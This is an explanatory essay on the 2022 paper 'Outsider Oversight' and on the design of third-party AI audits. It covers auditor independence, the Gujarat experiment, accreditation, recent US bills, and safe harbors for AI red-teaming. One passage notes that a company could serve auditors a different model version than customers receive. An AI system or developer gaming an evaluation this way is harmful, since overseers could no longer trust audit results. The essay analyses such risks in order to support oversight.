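# "Outsider Oversight" (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) and the design of third-party AI audits

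## The paper's question, method and reception

An AI audit checks how a system performs against stated expectations, standards or claims. Companies audit their own products, and regulators, consultants, journalists and academics audit them too, often with much less access. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked what AI policy could learn from fields with a longer record of auditing, such as finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that audits alone will probably not hold companies to account, and that accountability depends mostly on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens to the findings.

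Inioluwa Deborah Raji was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and had been a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group known for exposing errors in facial recognition. Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho were at Stanford, Honigsberg and Ho at its law school. Ho had studied restaurant inspections for years, and the paper uses some of that research as evidence.

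Raji had proposed a remedy before the four published anything together. *Radical Proposal* (2021), an October article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a three-part plan that Raji presented at an institute conference that November. A national incident reporting system would collect reports of harm and help set priorities for audits. An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the process. Certified auditors would have a right to company data, and a regulator would arrange access. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could run much of this because it already had an incident database, a way of vetting outside auditors and legal powers to obtain information.

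The preprint followed in June 2022, and Raji and colleagues published the final version that August at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society held in Oxford. It keeps all three parts of the 2021 plan, mostly in softer wording, but drops the specific role for the FTC. At least in public, the remedy came before the survey of other industries, so the survey is better read as a check on whether other fields do something similar than as the source of the ideas.

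### Which audits are independent

Auditors conventionally sort audits into three types. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or that partner's agent checks them, as when a public body tests a product for bias before buying it. A third-party audit is conducted by an "ostensibly independent" party engaged specifically for that purpose, usually against standards set in advance.

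Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight. Internal overseers have a direct employment or contractual tie to the auditee (the company or body under audit), and external overseers do not.

The two schemes classify some cases differently. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. "Outsider Oversight" gives this as an example of a third-party audit, but it was not external oversight because Facebook had hired the auditor. Officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who examine a medical AI tool before it goes on sale satisfy both definitions. Journalists, academics and campaigners have found bias in online advertising, tenant screening, criminal justice and hiring software, and their findings led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns. They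 are plainly external, but by convention their work is not called an audit.

Raji's own use of "third-party" had changed by this point. In the 2021 proposal, as Stanford HAI reported it, third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the company, an arrangement the 2022 paper calls external oversight. Under a law calling for a "third-party audit," the auditor could therefore be a paid consultant or an uninvited critic. "Outsider Oversight" looks at the specific arrangements of each audit instead of relying on the label.

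### Five complaints about AI audit policy

Raji and colleagues complained that lawmakers in 2022 were mostly writing rules for internal audits. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 listed what a company's impact assessment had to contain. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office even described the graphs and calculations it wanted to see on accuracy, fairness and explainability. Both set the form of an assessment on the assumption that insiders would carry it out. Raji and colleagues also cite New York City's measure on hiring tools, which fits less well because it asked for an "independent auditor". They later object that the measure never settled who would select or vet the auditor.

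Insiders may also neglect the people a system affects. A company that sells policing software attends to the police who use it, but residents of the neighbourhoods where they use it may want something quite different. Internal teams can also drift towards what is easy to measure. Critics had faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, a seller of hiring software, for focusing on fairness more than on privacy, misinformation and whether a product worked.

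"Outsider Oversight" also criticizes conflicts of interest. It reports that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved central to its product plans. Press reports had also described Facebook suppressing its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

When lawmakers did provide for outsiders, they allowed only a few kinds. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserved outside access to data for academic researchers. American bills relied on the FTC for enforcement, and the 2022 bill called for the agency to hire 75 new staff, which "Outsider Oversight" interpreted as an admission that it lacked capacity.

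Public testers had failures too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial facial recognition for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring these differences after outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of them, and found misidentification rates for African American and Asian people up to 100 times the rate for white men. When the FDA assessed medical AI, it largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. Raji has an interest in the NIST example, having held a fellowship at the League behind *Gender Shades* and co-written a follow-up study. The example is still useful evidence against assuming that a government tester will test for the right things merely because no company pays it.

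All five complaints are based on individual cases. "Outsider Oversight" does not count how many proposals relied on internal audits or how often such audits failed.

### Thirteen audit programmes

For alternatives, Raji and colleagues turned to thirteen audit programmes outside AI policy, nearly all of them run or required by US government bodies, and compared them on five features:

- **Target and scope:** how a programme decides whom to audit, and against what criteria.
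- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate between clients.
- **Auditor privileges:** the access an auditor gets, and any protection against retaliation.
- **Professional standards:** rules of method and conduct, including accreditation, which is recognition of an auditor as competent.
- **Post-audit action:** recommendations, remedies and disclosure.

The table below gives part of their comparison.

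| Programme | Type | What leads to an audit | Who selects and pays | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software quality assurance | First-party | Company's choice | Auditee | Documents, site visits |
| Environmental Protection Agency self-audit policy | First-party | Company's choice | Auditee | Company's disclosure, further agency requests |
| Confectionery suppliers | Second-party | Elective | Auditee | Site visits |
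| Telecoms equipment already on sale | Third-party | Random sampling | Auditee | Laboratory tests |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Third-party | Risk | Auditee | Site visits, documents |
| Children's products | Third-party | Required of all | Auditee | Laboratory tests |
| Organic labelling | Third-party | Required of all | Auditee | Site visits |
| Financial statements | Third-party | Required of all | Auditee | Site visits, accounts, governance frameworks |
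| California greenhouse gas reports | Third-party | Required of all | Auditee | Site visits, emissions and product data, interviews |
| Aviation whistleblower disclosures | Third-party | Complaint | Regulator | Documents |
| Clinical trials | Third-party | Complaint | Regulator | Site visits, patient records |
| Drugs already on sale | Third-party | Risk or complaint | Regulator | Post-approval studies, clinical trials |
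| Nursing homes | Third-party | Required of all | Regulator | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews |

The comparison's confectionery row describes a single two-year audit, taken from a published case study, because second-party audits vary with their contracts. The paper's appendix also attaches two descriptions to the wrong programmes. In fact, the Federal Communications Commission's programme has certification bodies test samples of telecoms products after they reach the market, and the FDA's collects reports of harmful drug events from patients and health workers. Some entries are also coded coarsely. For example, the comparison lists clinical-trial audits as complaint-driven, although the appendix describes both routine FDA audits and audits that follow a complaint.

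Some patterns are fairly reliable. Nearly every programme has specific standards for what the auditor should check. Of the ten third-party programmes, six use private auditors chosen by the auditee and four use public agencies. The public agencies mostly wait for a complaint or a sign of risk before auditing, which Raji et al. attribute to limited capacity. The exception is nursing homes, which are inspected annually.

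All six of the third-party programmes in which the auditee picks and pays the auditor also require accreditation. The survey compares rules, so it cannot establish why these features occur together. Regulators may have made accreditation the condition for letting companies choose their own auditor. The survey also cannot show whether accreditation makes up for the conflict of interest. Only two of the six, financial audits and California's greenhouse gas checks, require auditors to rotate.

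Every programme also gives the auditor access to some information that outsiders would not normally have. "Outsider Oversight" contrasts this sharply with AI, where outside investigators struggle to get access. The contrast is fair, but the access varies widely between programmes. A nursing home inspector reads clinical records and interviews people on the premises, while a laboratory that tests a toy mainly needs the toy. The survey therefore supports the general claim that auditors need guaranteed access, but provides less evidence about how much access they should have to an AI system.

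Raji and colleagues reviewed published research under the same five headings to judge which features work. The research included a randomised trial with environmental auditors and studies of car emissions tests and restaurant inspections. They based their recommendations more on this review than on the table.

### HireVue's audit beside a financial audit

One of the paper's cases is an audit that HireVue commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy that specialises in algorithms. Comparing it with the yearly audit that listed US companies must undergo under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, makes the paper's argument easier to follow. In both cases the company chooses and pays the auditor, but nearly everything else about the audits differs.

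HireVue controlled the scope of its audit, and ORCAA reviewed only one of the company's assessments of job candidates. A listed company cannot limit the scope of its financial audit in this way, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a check of both its financial reports and the internal controls behind them.

Financial auditors face independence rules that HireVue's consultant did not. They may not have close relationships with their clients or help prepare the statements they will audit, and the lead partner must rotate. Regulators can fine auditors who break these rules or bar them from the industry.

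ORCAA also had much less access than financial auditors, who visit the companies they audit and examine their accounts and governance. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA worked from HireVue's documentation and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

Financial auditing is also an organized profession, with accreditation, common standards and a public board (the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) that inspects auditors' work. "Outsider Oversight" found no agreement in AI auditing on what a good audit involves or who may carry one out.

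After the audit, HireVue publicized it through its own public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. By contrast, anyone can look up a listed company's financial audit report and the name of the audit partner in a public database.

"Outsider Oversight" argues that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company being audited selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences whatever the auditor finds. The auditor can then answer only the questions the company chose, using material the company provided, so the company's own staff could have produced much the same report. The company also decides who reads the auditor's report.

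The claim depends on all of those conditions being present. Clients also pay for financial audits, which creates a real conflict of interest, but the law stops them from controlling scope and access, and the report reaches investors. Changing who pays would therefore not have fixed much if HireVue still controlled scope, access and publication.

The HireVue case illustrates how control by the auditee could weaken an audit, but it is thin evidence and cannot show what ORCAA's audit missed. "Outsider Oversight" relies on a 2021 *Fast Company* article by Alex Engler for the dispute over how HireVue presented the results, and it has no second audit conducted on better terms to compare with ORCAA's.

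### What the authors leave open

Raji and colleagues describe their evidence as selective and incomplete because it comes from so many fields, and they confine the analysis mainly to the United States. They also mix audits with government inspections, arguing that public and private examiners often look for the same faults. This seems reasonable for product defects but less obviously so for questions of payment, since a public inspector does not depend on the auditee for the next contract. They do not oppose internal audits, but they object to relying on them alone.

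"Outsider Oversight" reviews each feature of audit design separately, which is its most important limitation for anyone who wants to use it. The paper concedes that access may only matter when the auditor is also independent. It recommends the features as a package, but the studies behind its recommendations typically examine one feature in one industry, so they cannot show how much of the package a government could drop before the rest stopped working.

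"Outsider Oversight" also declines to say whether the reforms should come through legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation. This omission matters because an oversight board with legal powers can discipline an uncooperative auditor, while a voluntary board may only be able to withdraw its approval.

### Reception

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, cites the paper in a footnote as one of eight earlier works that its vision builds on, and credits it for an audit system design based on a survey of other industries. Raji co-wrote two of the other works in the footnote, so her ideas could also have reached the proposal through those.

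It is safer to say that the US government's main report on the subject agrees with "Outsider Oversight" than that the paper influenced it. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. It recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk AI systems where regulators have the authority, more federal support for independent auditors, and government help with access. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) also lists federal guidelines for audits and auditors among the recommendations. The agency knew Raji's work, since the report cites two other audit papers she co-wrote, *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Change From the Outside*. But it was more favorable to internal evaluations, which it judged more mature than independent ones at the time, and it wanted a mix of both.

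Raji later studied how often AI audits change anything, a question that *Outsider Oversight* mostly leaves aside. In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane, Raji and three co-authors sorted AI audits by who performs them, including regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and consultancies. They found that only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

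## Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report may lose the business. Leniency rarely hurts the auditor, since few readers can check the report. Clients also learn which auditors are accommodating and move to them, so the strict firms shrink. This can happen without bribery and without auditors thinking of their work as dishonest.

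Raji and colleagues would break this dependence in several ways. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay, so that clients no longer pay auditors directly. The oversight board that Raji had proposed in 2021 would also decide the scope of audits. It could make auditors rotate between clients, ban auditors from selling other services to companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. The board's control over scope matters because a company can influence an audit without finding a lenient auditor. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions in its own "cooperative audit". The European Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act would not have prevented these problems, since it treated auditors as independent even when the platform chose and paid them.

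### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons each year, measured emissions and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

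Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings, because the prices were too low. An audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and even the average price that plants reported was less than the visits and laboratory work should have cost at most plants.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to a new arrangement with four parts:

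- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the scheme assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but not where it would happen.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

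The other half kept hiring their own auditors, and the agency repeated readings at a random sample of these plants too. In 29% of these plants' audits, the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit when the agency's reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 80%.

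Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' work across the two groups and found that the same person reported more honestly under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore did not come simply from bringing in more honest people.

A survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why those plants reacted most. The reductions in air and water pollution therefore depended on the regulator's willingness to punish as well as on better audits.

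Raji and colleagues summarize the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them instead of the audited firm. This attributes too much to the source of payment, because the plants also lost the power to choose or dismiss the auditor, the fee rose above the market rate, and the auditors' readings were checked with repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a single package and say they cannot separate their effects experimentally. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year. They also note that auditors could have kept the higher fee and reported as before. A government that copied the central fund but skipped the repeat measurements would be using a design that the trial did not test.

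Gujarat's old audit system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator required technical qualifications and recertified audit teams every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification, which would void its reports for other plants. False reporting was still common. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a perfunctory review, so auditors had little reason to fear the penalties.

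It is unclear how far this applies to AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn against assuming that it applies to other sectors. A pollution reading can be checked by having a second team sample the same outlet a fortnight later and comparing the two numbers. Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated in a similar way, such as a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A judgement that a company's safety management is adequate is much harder to repeat, and two competent auditors might honestly disagree about it.

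### What other industries add

Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines auditors. But companies still hired and paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress required only the lead partner to rotate. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

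The PCAOB seems to have improved audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which its inspections raised audit quality by pushing weaker auditors out of the market. In another, auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. The second study is less convincing because the two groups also differ in other ways. Together the studies are decent support for an AI oversight board that inspects audits as well as writing rules.

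Vehicle testing shows the commercial pressure most clearly. Owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Financial auditors also did worse work when a client had shown it was willing to buy other services from them later. Raji and colleagues cite at least one exception, in which cross-selling did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

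Like the Gujarat trial, these studies do not separate the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses it. Credit ratings come closer to isolating payment, because some agencies charge the company they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of one agency of each kind rating the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated company plausibly had more business at stake. One would expect this pattern if payment itself affects ratings, though the comparison was not an experiment.

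The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker than the popularity of rotation in policy proposals suggests. Auditors do appear to be more lenient with clients they know, as an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found for monitors returning to sites they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn the client's business, and a large platform's advertising data could take a long time to understand. A study of partner rotation in financial auditing found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, possibly because the new partner noticed old errors. In Gujarat, the three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. If the client also chooses the replacement, the new auditor has the same reason to be lenient.

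### Accreditation or licensing

A licence is government permission required to do the work, whereas accreditation usually comes from a non-governmental body, which can also withdraw it. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation for AI auditors because they expect demand for audits to grow quickly, and substantial evidence suggests that licensing reduces the supply of a service. Government agencies are also short of the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems themselves. Accreditation still allows a public body to supervise auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting.

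Research on whether licensing improves quality is discouraging. Several studies found that stricter or looser licensing of accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. Stricter rules for dentists did not improve average results for patients, and studies of teachers have had mixed results.

The evidence for training is better. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and more consistent. In supplier audits, better-trained teams found significantly more violations.

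However, a licensing agency could require training and peer review as easily as an accreditation body could, so these results do not show which is better. They also concern inconsistency among food inspectors, which training can fix, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had the required qualifications and reported falsely when it suited the client. Accreditation helps prevent false reporting only if the accrediting body checks auditors' work and is prepared to expel them. The US Food and Drug Administration's scheme for food auditors at least clearly allows the agency to withdraw accreditation from an auditor who certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

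### Later proposals for AI auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini, catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations doing algorithmic audits or closely related work, and got survey answers from 152 people. It recommended formal evaluation of auditors but listed accreditation only as a possible further step.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in other industries to work out which AI audits governments should conduct themselves. They concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could audit company governance and security, and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A large jurisdiction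 such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for the government's share of the work. Under this proposal, companies would not pay the auditor where a lenient report could do the most damage, but the proposal requires public expertise that is in short supply, which is why Raji and colleagues favoured accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers and in specialties. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and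 audit firms.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and examines the whole organization. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a narrow audit as a thorough one, but they do little about who hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to the auditee-pays model,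 and an appendix covers its risks and possible replacements.

Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate models or sell assurance, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations could gain work if governments or customers demanded audits.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The most detailed US attempt to write such rules into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that treats companies differently by size. It defines a "large" developer of frontier models as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would have to hire a third party every year to check whether they followed their own published safety frameworks. A developer could pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the findings, and neither could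 have a financial interest in the other.

The payment rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not the main one, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract. These auditors also don't need a licence, so the company is the first to judge whether they are competent.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organization to judge whether their safety framework and practices are adequate. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers after examining their methods and their independence from the AI industry. The House bill departs from the advice in "Outsider Oversight" by choosing licensing over accreditation. Its drafters seem to have anticipated a shortage of verifiers. The requirement to retain one starts a year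 after the department first licenses a verifier with capacity for a client, and Congress's audit office must report annually on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

The company would still choose its verifier from the licensed pool. But the department must revoke the licence if models the verifier passed turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company failed to fix it. A verifier that is lenient with one client could therefore lose its whole business. This is a better incentive than the large developers' auditors would have, though Gujarat had a similar threat on paper. The threat will deter verifiers only if the department looks for mistakes before a disaster exposes them. The department could order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but the bill sets no minimum rate for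 such checks and does not require a different verifier to do them. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Its audit provisions contain no rotation rule or explicit ban on selling other services, although conflict-of-interest regulations could add both for verifiers.

The House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee session to amend it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By the middle of that month, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses.

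The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements of their own for third-party audits and verification of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. California's law, signed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not make them hire an auditor. Under the federal bill, a state probably could not assign auditors to frontier developers at random.

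The White House accord of September 2026 is much less detailed. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

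| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who vets | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Regulator | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | Central pool | Regulator | Technical agency, 20% chance |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Developer | Developer, against a competence test in the bill | No routine recheck |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from a licensed pool | Developer, by implication | Commerce Department | Commerce Department may order a reassessment |
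| White House accord | Developer | Developer, by implication | No set standard | No set procedure |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord never defines who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that auditors must have accreditation, but the accord does leave these questions open. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes a related complaint about the FRONTIER Act, calling the bill a step forward that lacks "truly independent verification". That article appeared in a trade publication for accountants, who could also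 win some of this work.

### The case for letting companies hire

Companies can hire an auditor quickly. The accord's signatories agreed in early December to do so by the end of the month, whereas a new public inspectorate would first need a budget, staff and probably a law. Private firms can also pay for scarce technical expertise that agencies struggle to recruit, and the company creating the risk bears the cost. The arrangement is also politically easier to adopt. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, even though it would face audits itself. OpenAI may want scrutiny, or it may prefer this version to a stricter one.

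Most of these arguments support using private auditors and charging the industry, but they give weaker support for letting each company choose its own auditor. The Gujarat experiment used private auditors throughout and changed who assigned and paid them. A regulator could collect a levy from AI developers and assign licensed verifiers in the same way, without employing many auditors itself.

Random assignment needs several auditors who could each do the job. Gujarat's auditors all took the same few kinds of measurement, but an AI auditor who is good at testing models for cyberattack skills may know little about corporate governance. If there are few qualified firms and few very large developers, an auditor might also be reluctant to offend the industry as a whole, even if no single company could dismiss it. Random assignment would help less in such a market, and repeat checks by someone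 outside the market would matter more.

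## Access to AI systems and legal protection for auditors

Even an independent auditor may learn very little if the company decides what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and algorithms the "most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing. They discuss several access problems, which need different remedies. If a company refuses to hand over information, the auditor needs a legal right to it. If the company has good reason to fear that opening up a model would expose trade secrets or users' data, the auditor needs a technical way to test the system without taking a copy. An auditor who investigates without permission, such as a journalist, needs protection from lawsuits and account bans, and a right to see documents does little to provide it.

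### How companies interfere with audits

Some of the evidence comes from audits that the company had agreed to. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found that labour audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations. The analyst blamed this partly on managers, who screened information and interviews before they reached the auditors.

Inspections can also change what they measure. Patients at 205 National Health Service hospitals in England thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced visits could be better for spotting organizational problems. An AI company can change what an inspector sees more easily than a hospital can, because it can send an auditor's queries to a different version of the model from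 the one customers use.

Social scientists who worked with Facebook by agreement got their data late and incomplete, without a clear guide to what it meant. Uninvited auditors have fared worse. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

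These cases are good evidence that companies obstruct audits, but not that access matters more than independence or scope, a ranking Raji and colleagues offer as their own impression. Facial recognition is evidence against that ranking, since *Gender Shades* needed only ordinary commercial products to find the demographic differences that NIST's test had missed.

### Testing a system without taking a copy

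Raji and colleagues reject trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, since every audit programme they surveyed gave auditors some confidential information. They propose mediated access, as in the same NIST test. The companies' models run behind a custom interface, so NIST can submit face images and record the results without examining how each model works. An oversight board could vet the auditors, who would get as much access as their audit's scope required.

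This is an example of black-box access, in which the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. White-box access extends to a model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). An interface could return activations without releasing the weights, so mediated access can include some of these internal workings. Raji and colleagues don't discuss how much internal access it should provide for different kinds of audit.

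### Protection from lawsuits and account bans

*Outsider Oversight* discusses legal immunity in one short paragraph and leaves the conditions largely to professional standards. Auditors could lose their credentials if they sold a company's information to competitors, used the data for other purposes or handled it carelessly. This explains how an auditor might lose protection but not who would grant it, since a professional body cannot stop a company from suing.

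*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) made a much fuller proposal. At the time, most leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited common safety tests, such as trying to bypass a model's guardrails. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who had found that the generator's output plagiarized existing images.

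They asked companies to make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company would not sue people who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize these researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan had done for research on Meta's data.

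A safe harbor's protection depends largely on who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their existing safe harbors, which mainly covered conventional security flaws. A researcher with embarrassing findings would have had to rely on the company's goodwill. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to depend on the researcher's conduct, which the researcher could defend in court if necessary. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

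Longpre et al. drew many of their observations from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who never started their research because of the legal risk. The paper therefore shows that some researchers lost access, but cannot establish how much research the legal risk prevented.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) later proposed that companies refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. But such a promise covers only the company that makes it. Some flaws transfer between companies' models (Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025), so a researcher who wants to know how far a flaw has spread may need promises from several companies. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, launched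 a shared standard (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It could help if enough AI companies adopt it.

### Where the law stands

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both lawsuits and criminal charges over unauthorized access to a computer. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to see information do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The court left open whether a company's terms of service alone can make part of a system off limits.

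In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes this policy as one of the models for HackerOne's standard. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities, a definition that may not cover testing a chatbot for racial bias. It also does not stop a company from suing. In 2024, cybersecurity experts were still asking the department to protect people who test AI, according to *Justice Department is being urged to protect researchers testing AI platforms* (McLaughlin, 2024).

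Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk, because it prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption for studies of AI "trustworthiness", and NTIA supported them. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024 (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harm came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201 (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). That December, the office clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate the section (Alger, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, 2024). This reduced researchers' risk under copyright law, but companies could still close their accounts.

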